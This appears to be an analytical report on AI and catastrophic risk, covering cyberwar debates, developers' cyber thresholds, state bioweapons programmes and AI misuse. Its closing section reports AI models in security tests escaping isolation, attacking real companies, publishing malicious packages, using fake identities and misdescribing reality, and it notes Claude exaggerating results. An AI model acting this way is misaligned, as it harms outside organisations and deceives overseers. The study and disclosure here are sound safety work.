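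The best-known version came from Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, who had led the CIA during the operation that killed bin Laden. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech to business executives on 11 October 2012, Panetta (2012) said that "an aggressor nation or extremist group" could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water or shut down much of the power grid. The worst scenario, several such attacks at once combined with a physical attack, would be a cyber Pearl Harbor, causing "physical destruction and the loss of life" and paralysing the nation. He called the present "a pre-9/11 moment" and urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill.

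The phrase thus refers to a predicted attack on infrastructure that would be sudden, kill people and cripple a country. The attacks that Panetta said had already happened were different. The most destructive, a virus called Shamoon, was expensive sabotage that ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company but killed nobody.

### The critics

*An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, objected that the government's evidence was "shaky at best". Later critics asked whether an "electronic Pearl Harbor" would count as war, and whether anyone would gain from it.

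Thomas Rid, then at King's College London, argued in "Cyber War Will Not Take Place" (2012) that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of coercing an opponent, and have a political purpose. He found no cyber attack that met all three conditions. He classed politically motivated cyber attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which states also practise in peacetime. John Stone replied in "Cyber War Will Take Place" that violence need not be lethal, so an attack that only destroys machinery could still be an act of war.

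The definition matters to lawyers and generals, but a city without power for a month would suffer equally under either one. Rid's point about the difficulty of cyberattacks is more relevant to AI. He discussed Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The Wilson Quarterly (2012), summarising his article, noted that Stuxnet's designers needed superb intelligence about their target and probably a great deal of money. AI models can make it cheaper to find flaws and write code. They would help less with obtaining private details about a particular plant, unless they could first break into the computers that hold them.

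The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that pessimists had concentrated on what attackers could do and neglected what they would gain. Engineers can usually restore power and communications fairly quickly, so an attacker who wants a lasting advantage has to use physical force while the victim is still disabled. To make a threat believable, an attacker has to reveal the weakness it would exploit, which the victim can then fix. Anonymity also has drawbacks for attackers, because nobody can surrender to an unknown attacker, and terrorists usually want credit for what they do.

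Gartzke then applied this reasoning to Pearl Harbor itself. Japan wanted to disable the American fleet long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and prepare its defences. The raid made sense only as part of that larger campaign, and it still led to Japan's defeat. On this view, which the Belfer Center's *Making Sense of Cyberwar* summarizes as "Cyberwar benefits the strong," cyber attacks mainly benefit states that already have strong armed forces.

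The argument is strongest for governments and groups with political demands. It is weaker for Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", whose members want destruction for its own sake, and it barely applies to criminals, who only need the victim to pay. Gartzke and Panetta also disagree less than their language suggests, since Panetta's worst scenario included a physical attack.

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton studied how Americans used the analogy from 1991 to 2016 and found that its meaning had hardly changed. Government officials were mainly responsible for spreading it, often without evidence or a clear idea of who the attacker would be, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically.

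*Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (C4ISRNET, 2019) argued that the analogy did real damage, because a fixation on infrastructure left the United States watching for the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. That operation relied largely on stealing and publishing emails, which looked nothing like Pearl Harbor, but it is harder to show that the analogy caused the failure. Months earlier, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, so at least one very senior official did not share the fixation.

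### Steady harm or restraint?

The critics instead expect a steady flow of smaller harms. States steal secrets and occasionally sabotage something, while criminals steal money or lock a company's files for ransom. One can take these harms very seriously without expecting a Pearl Harbor. Lucas Kello, whose argument with Jon Lindsay appeared as *Correspondence*, thinks cyber weapons are "expanding the range of possible harms between the concepts of war and peace".

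Cyberattacks have disrupted the kind of infrastructure Panetta had in mind. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and in May 2021 a ransomware gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. But Ukrainian operators restored power within hours and the pipeline reopened within a week, much as Gartzke would have predicted.

People who still expect a catastrophe can reply that states are capable of causing one but have chosen to hold back. A study on a Cato Institute reading list concludes that countries have incentives to moderate their actions in cyberspace. They may fear retaliation or be saving their access for a war. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that a Chinese state group had established itself in critical infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. If states are holding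 back, the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of whether one is possible.

Government restraint is also the best reason to apply the post-2001 template to cyber attacks. If governments hold back because they fear retaliation, an AI model that gave the same ability to people who do not fear it would remove an important protection.

The war in Ukraine is a partial test of why highly destructive cyberattacks are rare. Since February 2022, Russia has had little reason to spare Ukraine's infrastructure. It has attacked Ukrainian networks repeatedly, but its missiles and drones have done far more damage to the power grid. This suggests that such cyberattacks are rare at least partly because their usefulness is limited. The war does not show what a group without missiles would do, or how Russia would treat a country it feared more.

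### What the developers' thresholds describe

OpenAI's framework addresses "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks a risk closely only if the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", among other conditions. These criteria resemble the idea of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but one of the framework's two cyber thresholds describes a different kind of threat.

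| Developer | What the model could do | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Many more of the attacks that already happen |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | A single catastrophe |
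| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Either |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | No formal threshold, but a commitment to test for help with sophisticated, destructive attacks | Closer to a catastrophe |

OpenAI explains the High threshold by citing the danger of "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". A large enough increase in extortion could eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but the losses would build up gradually and companies would have time to respond. The threshold is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's own condition that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The Critical threshold fits that condition better, because its stated danger is "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems. Such an actor is more or less the superempowered individual, using a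 computer as the weapon.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, describes the High level differently, applying it to models that can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws or help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industry. This sounds more like the work of a spy agency than of ordinary criminals.

Google DeepMind moved away from focusing on catastrophic attacks. Its first framework, in May 2024, included a threshold for a model that enabled an amateur to carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure. In February 2025 the company instead asked whether a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten. The later reference to "expected harm" covers both catastrophic and moderate attacks, because one rare disaster and many moderate attacks can have the same expected harm.

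Cyber policy now uses the language of barriers too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", wording very close to that of the EU's code of practice.

California's law applies its $1 billion damage threshold to each incident separately. A thousand extortion attacks that cost $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but none would come near the threshold. A company that measured only catastrophic risk as the law defines it could miss the more likely harm from many smaller attacks.

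### Attacks and tests in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threaten to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The company also described a ransomware seller who seemed unable to build a working product without AI. That seller is a much better example of the unskilled attacker than anyone in the history of biological terrorism, though the seller's aim was money.

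In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It was highly confident that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was responsible. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented login details, so people had to check its results.

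Some security researchers doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested, because the company published few details they could check. Even if Anthropic overestimated the autonomy, both disclosures support the view that the harm is steady. The attackers wanted secrets and money, and they used AI mostly to do work that would otherwise have needed more people.

AI models have quickly improved at hacking tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on "capture the flag" exercises in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In these exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. They are easier than real attacks in one important respect, because the player knows there is a way in.

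OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber attack in February 2026. By 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a model called Astra, and on 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also said that in expert-led tests, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

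These results meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, but they are weaker evidence for the harm the definition is meant to anticipate. A browser exploit is as useful to a spy or a thief as to someone who wants to cut off a city's power. The published tests measured whether Astra could break in, but not whether it could then cause lasting physical damage, which would probably require knowledge of particular industrial equipment. They also could not measure whether anyone would want to cause such damage.

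Despite the classification, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of Astra on 3 September, with stronger safeguards and the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated ones may alert the company, so much of the protection depends on watching accounts as well as refusing requests.

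The Chinese company Moonshot planned to let anyone download its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, so it could not rely on monitoring accounts. Instead, it removed material about cyber attacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so removing the material eliminated less than a fifth of the improvement.

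Moonshot deserves some credit for accepting a weaker score on a test that customers might care about. Removing data is also one of the few safeguards that still work after a company publishes a model's weights, though people can try to teach the model what it missed. But the result is much less encouraging than O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with biological material. Someone who understands how software works can often see how it might fail, so a model that is good at programming will probably learn a good deal about hacking even without the hacking manuals. A single score also doesn't show which skills the model lost. It may have lost some of the most dangerous ones, or only some that it could easily relearn.

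### Why biology is a poor guide

AI companies cover biological and cyber attacks in the same frameworks, with similar levels and safeguards. The two problems differ in at least three ways that affect what a good policy would be.

Cyber attacks are common, while very few biological attacks are known. Panetta said that people probed the Defense Department's networks millions of times a day. Researchers can therefore track intrusions, ransom payments and how long it takes attackers to use a newly discovered flaw, and see whether these change as AI models improve. A forecast about AI and cybercrime can be proved wrong within a year, which is rarely possible for a forecast about biological attacks.

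The data still have gaps, because many victims do not disclose attacks and it is often impossible to tell whether an attacker used AI. Both of Anthropic's disclosures concerned its own model, which it could monitor. Developers cannot monitor a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, so published cases may overrepresent the models that companies watch most carefully.

Cyber attackers can also recover quickly from failure. An intruder who fails against one company can try another the same afternoon, while a group that fails with a biological weapon may have lost months or years of work. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into each target. Thirty attempts would produce 1.5 successes on average, and 300 would produce 15. An AI model that cut the cost of each attempt by 90%, without improving the attacker's skill, would produce ten times as many victims for the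 same money. Tests that measure only whether a novice can now complete an attack would not detect this increase.

**Defenders need the same abilities.** A security team looks for flaws in much the same way as an attacker does, then fixes them. OpenAI, for example, began reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its test of Astra to the software's maintainers. Once they release a fix, everyone who installs it is protected, whereas a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute.

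Withholding cyber skills from models therefore has a downside for security as well as for convenience. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, introduced in November 2026 for vetted defenders, that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes for them. Moonshot removed training material, a cruder choice that weakens the model for a hospital's security staff as well as for the people attacking the hospital.

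Defenders do not always win this exchange, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and many organisations take months to install updates. Operators of factories and water systems may run equipment for decades and be unable to update it at all. A sudden increase in known flaws could harm these operators even if defenders found most of the flaws first.

States are among the most capable attackers, and many criminal gangs are also skilled, so the unskilled attacker of the post-2001 template is a poor starting point for thinking about AI cyber risk. The group in Anthropic's espionage case could probably have attacked the same 30 organisations without Claude, but it would have needed more people or more time. For such an attacker, the important question is how many operations each expert can run at once.

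That weakens the case for safeguards built mainly around novices. Refusals and account checks may stop a beginner, but an intelligence agency can buy accounts under false names, steal a model, or use one made in its own country. Better defences work against all of these attackers, whether or not they use AI.

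## State weapons programmes as a missing reference class

Most accounts of AI and cyber attack include governments, but far fewer accounts of AI and biological weapons do. Those usually concern a terrorist or a disturbed loner. Yet governments ran most of the biological weapons programmes on record, and one government's wartime attacks caused almost all the known casualties.

### The record since 1915

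In 2017 W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University reviewed the evidence on 44 countries suspected since 1915 of having biological weapons programmes. He concluded that 23 had or probably had one, three only considered starting one, and 18 probably never had one. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, calls this the most comprehensive unclassified study. By Carus's count, about two in five suspicions were wrong. The American programme began partly because intelligence officials in the early 1940s wrongly believed that Germany had one.

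Most of the programmes were small. In the presentation *Biological Weapons*, Carus (2018) described them as mostly short-lived and suited to battlefield use, sabotage or assassination. Only two could have caused mass casualties over a large area. A history from the National Defense University identifies the American and Soviet programmes as the largest and most advanced. It also reports that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians, whom Japan attacked before and during the Second World War. Very few uses of biological weapons since 1945 are known.

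The table compares four programmes. The staff numbers come from NTI's *United States Biological Overview* and, for the Soviet Union and Iraq, from Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*.

| Programme | Years | Staff | Main aims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early 1940s to 1969 | About 4,000 in 1945 | Retaliation, later wider use in war | A stockpile, which the government destroyed |
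| Soviet Union | About 1928 to 1992 | About 65,000 at 40 to 50 sites | An advantage over the United States | The largest programme ever, with no confirmed use in war |
| Iraq | 1983 to 1991, after a failed start in the 1970s | About 500 | Deterring Israel and Iran | Filled bombs and warheads, never used |
| South Africa | 1981 to 1993 | Not known | Assassination, crowd control, protecting troops | No sign of large-scale biological production |

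President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, just after it had succeeded and against the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* puts the effort at 25 years. Nixon thought the weapons had little use in battle and were a weaker deterrent than nuclear weapons. According to NTI, he also hoped to deflect criticism of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and to encourage other countries to disarm.

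At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to expand its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision partly to scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and some biologists chose to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. In 1973, a year after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, the government created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but senior Russian officials have since denied it.

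The CIA reported in 1969 that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons. Smithson considers this badly wrong. But by her own account, Soviet commanders lost interest in these weapons in the late 1960s, once they had a large nuclear arsenal, and an influential biochemist then changed their minds. The CIA's report may have been roughly accurate when it was written but outdated within two years.

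Iraq turned to biological weapons after Israel bombed its nuclear reactor in 1981. By the mid-1980s, the programme chose staff more for loyalty to the ruling party than for grades or technical skill, much as Aum Shinrikyo favoured religious rank. Iraq had filled about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents by the Gulf War of January 1991, but United Nations inspectors later concluded that it was still years from being able to spread them effectively. Its missile commander regarded the warheads as weapons of terror with no military value.

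South Africa's Project Coast was closer to a criminal enterprise. *The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (Gould and Folb, 2000) draws on documents from a public hearing of the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Witnesses said that only one man, the military doctor Wouter Basson, knew the details. The committee above him apparently preferred not to ask, although senior officers had an obvious reason to say so afterwards. The programme supplied poisons for killing individual opponents of apartheid, which is far easier than building a weapon of mass destruction.

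### What states would gain from AI

Attempts to acquire biological weapons look much more common among states than among apocalyptic groups. If 23 of the world's roughly 195 countries have had a programme, that is about one in eight. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, quote a remark that the world once had 3,000 named apocalyptic groups. Even if ten of those had tried to make a biological weapon, which is more than anyone has documented, that would be one in 300. The 3,000 figure is rough, but it would have to be many times too high to close the gap.

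A government is much more likely than a cult to have a weapons programme, but probably less likely to use what the programme produces. Aum sprayed nearly everything it made, while the Soviet Union and the United States kept their weapons in reserve for decades.

States also face different obstacles. A government can provide laboratories, trained staff, protected sites and years of funding, so it has less need for a model that coaches beginners. Its difficulties tend to come later. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, for example, struggled to reproduce a weapon developed at another institute. Secrecy makes such difficulties worse.

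Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, told its scientists not to talk to colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, and few of them knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. An AI system with access to everyone's records could pass lessons between teams that were not allowed to meet. It would also put all the programme's secrets in one place, which a security service might not tolerate.

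A state weapons programme needs its staff, but they are also a risk to it. Smithson interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists and writes that many objected to the work but were afraid to leave. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. If AI let a government do the same work with a few hundred people instead of tens of thousands, the government would have fewer potential defectors to watch and fewer buildings to hide.

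A small improvement may matter more for a state than for a novice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 10% chance at each of five stages, while a state programme has an 80% chance at four stages and 20% at the fifth. The novice's overall chance is one in 100,000, and the state's is about 8%. If AI doubles the chance at one of the novice's stages and at the state's weak one, both overall chances double, the novice's to one in 50,000 and the state's to about 16%.

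States are not necessarily the greater danger overall, because that also depends on who would use the weapon. Carus, an expert on the history of state programmes, still thought in 2018 that non-state actors were more likely than states to use such weapons in future. He expected new state programmes to be small and perhaps aimed at individuals, small groups or farming.

### Where states appear in AI threat models

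After 2001, American thinking grouped hostile states with terrorists, most clearly in the case for invading Iraq. Many AI threat models covered only terrorists. *Biodefense Blind Spot* (Nabi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's worry in 2025 about "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber. The threshold that six companies shared that year also concerned people with limited expertise.

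States are not entirely missing, though. Anthropic added a threshold for state programmes in March 2025, and the well-funded team described in its 2026 policy could easily be working for a government. OpenAI's Critical threshold and the EU's code of practice also cover help to capable attackers, whoever employs them. In a 2024 report on AI and biological misuse, Sophie Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, divided threat actors into tiers.

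The gap is wider in tests of AI models. Published trials have mostly tested novices, students, individual biologists or small teams. No public trial seems to have measured what a model adds to a large, well-equipped team with years to work. Such a trial would be expensive, and its results would be useful to people trying to build weapons. But without one, a company that sets a threshold for state programmes has little evidence to judge whether a model has crossed it.

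Recent writing on AI and biology differs on whether to focus on state programmes or non-state attackers. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* criticises assessments for concentrating on lone actors and small groups, and draws much of its evidence from state programmes. Nabi notes that American strategy in 2022 acknowledged programmes in Russia, North Korea, China and Iran. He still fears non-state attackers most, because he thinks revulsion at biological weapons restrains governments but not terrorists who reject it.

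The number of states with programmes today is uncertain. Yassif and her co-authors write that there is evidence of several. In 2018, Carus found no public reporting that any country maintained a large programme, though the United States could not confirm that all the old programmes had ended. Zilinskas believed that parts of the Soviet programme survived in Russia, whose military biological institutes remained closed to outsiders.

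### The case for leaving states to governments

Yassif, Korol and Kane give a reason to treat terrorists and states differently. Terrorists usually lack money and trained people, so denying them materials and expertise can work. States have both, so the better strategy is to convince them that a programme isn't worth having by raising the chance of exposure and punishment. An AI company can restrict the information its models provide, but it has little influence over what a government wants, so on this view states should be handled through treaties and deterrence.

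The main treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that members comply. The Soviet programme continued for more than 15 years after the treaty took effect. South Africa ratified the treaty in 1975 and began Project Coast six years later. Gould (2006), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981-1995*, found that the treaty did not prevent the programme but influenced its structure, because the military designed the programme to avoid detection. She also found that the United States had enough information to know about the programme but did not press South Africa to end it until 1993.

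Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, two months before the September attacks. American officials thought violators could evade the inspections and inspectors might steal companies' secrets. After the anthrax letters, attention went mainly to terrorists, and negotiations on the draft never resumed.

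Iraq is the only country where international inspectors have tried to monitor biological weapons, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, and they did it fairly well. Iraq denied having an offensive programme in 1991 but admitted to one in 1995. Smithson credits the inspectors' persistence for the admission, while NTI's *Iraq Biological Overview* gives more weight to the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no evidence of plans for a new biological programme after 1996. Inspections can also help when they find nothing, because people running a programme may have to stop work, move equipment or destroy stocks if they expect inspectors.

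Treaties and deterrence have therefore done better at preventing use than at preventing development. Most of the 23 countries had given up their programmes by the time they joined the convention, but the ones that cheated were hard to find. AI that made a programme smaller would make it even harder to find. This is a stronger reason to improve inspections than to make chatbots stricter, though AI companies could help because their records might reveal a pattern of questions that governments could not detect by satellite.

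### Could a state simply use its own model?

Another objection, that governments can build or steal models and so avoid a company's safeguards, is convincing for the United States and China but weaker for a country like Iraq in the 1980s. Iraq had about 500 people in its programme and bought much of its equipment abroad. A modern equivalent would probably use whatever models it could buy or download.

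Downloading is the more serious problem because open-weight models are only slightly behind closed ones. Developers who worry about states should therefore pay more attention to what they release openly and less to how their chatbots answer questions.

Theft is a reason to guard models better. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required security against most attackers but did not commit the company to stopping the most capable state programmes. If a company expects some governments to steal its models, it has more reason to ask what those governments could do with them.

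Companies may also concentrate on amateurs because refusals work best against them. A state can split a suspicious question into ordinary ones for several specialists to ask, and its scientists can manage without the parts a model withholds. Refusals are still worth having for the attackers they stop, but it would be a mistake to judge the total danger by those attackers alone.

Vetting can fail against states because their weapons programmes can work through organisations that appear legitimate. Many Biopreparat sites made veterinary and pharmaceutical products. South Africa's front companies looked like private businesses, which gave their scientists free access to colleagues abroad. Iraq ordered supplies through its health ministry, and American suppliers sent it bacterial cultures between 1985 and 1989. A trusted-access scheme that checks whether a customer is a genuine research institution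 might well have approved some of these organisations, since much of what they told outsiders about their work was true. Excluding whole countries would have kept out the Soviet Union, but it would also have turned away every honest scientist there.

### Military uses of AI

Governments can also do harm with AI without making any banned weapon. In a 2024 paper, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that debate about dangerous uses of AI had concentrated on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons. They said this focus had crowded out discussion of how armed forces were already using AI, especially for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where a mistake can kill civilians.

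Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also objected to the policies that followed from the CBRN focus, such as reporting rules based on the amount of computing used in training. Their main concern about commercial models is the personal information in the training data, which those rules do not address. An adversary could use a model trained on such data to help track or target people. The three researchers suggested that governments might have to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

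Their claim that military uses deserve more scrutiny is easier to support than their claim that CBRN threats displaced them. Militaries already use AI, so nobody has to estimate the annual chance that they will. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But those contracts also suggest a simpler explanation for the silence about military uses, which is that companies and governments don't want to describe their own business as misuse. They might have said just as little if nobody had worried about biological weapons.

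Laws on AI make the same distinction. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Californian definition would cover a model that helped a terrorist kill 51 people, but not one that helped the American military kill the same number by mistake in a lawful operation. One reason for the exclusion is that a state legislature has little authority over the armed forces, and another is that the laws of war already cover the conduct of soldiers. But these definitions are an incomplete list of the ways AI might kill people, because they leave out the organisations with the most weapons.

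## Harm that no human attacker intends

Terrorists, criminals and governments at war all decide to hurt someone. AI systems can also cause harm that nobody decided on, and the post-2001 template handles this badly. Applied to AI, it assumes that:

- a person wants to do harm
- that person lacks a skill
- the AI model is a tool that supplies the skill on request
- the company running the model can identify the person or refuse to help

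When no human intends harm, there is nobody to deter and no malicious request for a filter to catch. Righetti's model of biological terrorism gives a risk of zero if nobody would attempt an attack, however badly an AI system behaves. That is reasonable for a model of terrorism, but anyone who used it to measure all the danger from AI would miss accidents and any harm that an AI system started.

Uplift is a useful measure only if the user lacks skills that the model can supply. A model that is only as good as an expert hacker may give that expert almost no uplift. If the same model began breaking into systems without being asked, its full ability would matter, rather than its advantage over a human baseline.

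A tool does nothing until someone uses it, and refusals work because someone has to ask. But an AI agent with a legitimate goal may take hundreds of steps that nobody requested, so the danger depends on how the system tends to behave. To use invented numbers, an agent that carried out ten million tasks a day and did something harmful in one task per million would commit ten harmful acts a day. Testing could easily miss the problem, because a developer would need about three million test runs without a harmful act to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. Even then, the result would apply only if the agent behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

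A company's AI system can harm someone else even when the company knows who its users are and has good reason to trust them. In several incidents in 2026, the users were testing the models' security skills.

### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and disclosed it on 9 September.

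All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises that the same outside company had built. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The table is based on the two accounts Anthropic published.

| Claude model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
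|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database of real records | Acknowledged that the company was real, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's systems | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |
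| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this in depth |

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

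CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers have had similar cases, so something peculiar to Claude's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the developers also test their models in similar ways, so the common cause could lie in the tests as much as in the models.

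### Accident, misuse or misalignment?

Misuse is the easiest to rule out. The testers did tell the models to attack something, but they meant a simulation.

There is a better case for calling the incidents accidents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had described the Hugging Face breach as "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and his *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic largely agreed at first, judging in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also told Congress that they were not "evidence of misaligned goals", in a letter it later walked back, according to a critic whose complaints appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The company still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments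 had been properly isolated.

An open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the attacks to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The September assessment called these faults biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

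The company changed its mind largely because of experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and altered the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. In July Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged by the internal research model's decision to stop, but when the researchers reran that moment, the model stopped only about one time in 18.

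Mythos 5 used methods its testers did not want, so misalignment best describes its incident. The British case supports this, because the testers had opened the connection on purpose and Mythos 5 still overstepped. The Opus 4.7 incident is closer to an accident, because the model mistook the company it attacked for its assigned target, although it hardly checked.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents and no attempt to hide evidence, which does not fit the popular idea of a machine with plans of its own. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word describes Mythos 5 particularly poorly, because the model did harm by pursuing its task too persistently.

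Part of the cause was an ordinary product decision. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded accepting failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, adding more such tasks lowered the average score for biased reasoning from about 4.1 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best.

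How often models behave like this depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs this serious, the ones behind its four incidents. But in a simulated exercise that Claude could not solve within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The exercise probably overstates the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the setting was fake. The transcript search is not very reassuring, though, because few of the 481 million runs would have offered both an impossible task and a way out.

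The label matters because it helps identify a remedy. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by what is mainly responsible for them, to find where people could intervene, and warn that most real cases will combine several causes. Better isolation and better training would both have helped here, but checking the users' backgrounds would not have.

### METR's review

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the commitments in Anthropic's safety policy had so far come into force mostly to deal with dangerous human users. Their report was a trial run for assessing misalignment, and they judged the risk of catastrophe very low but not negligible. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

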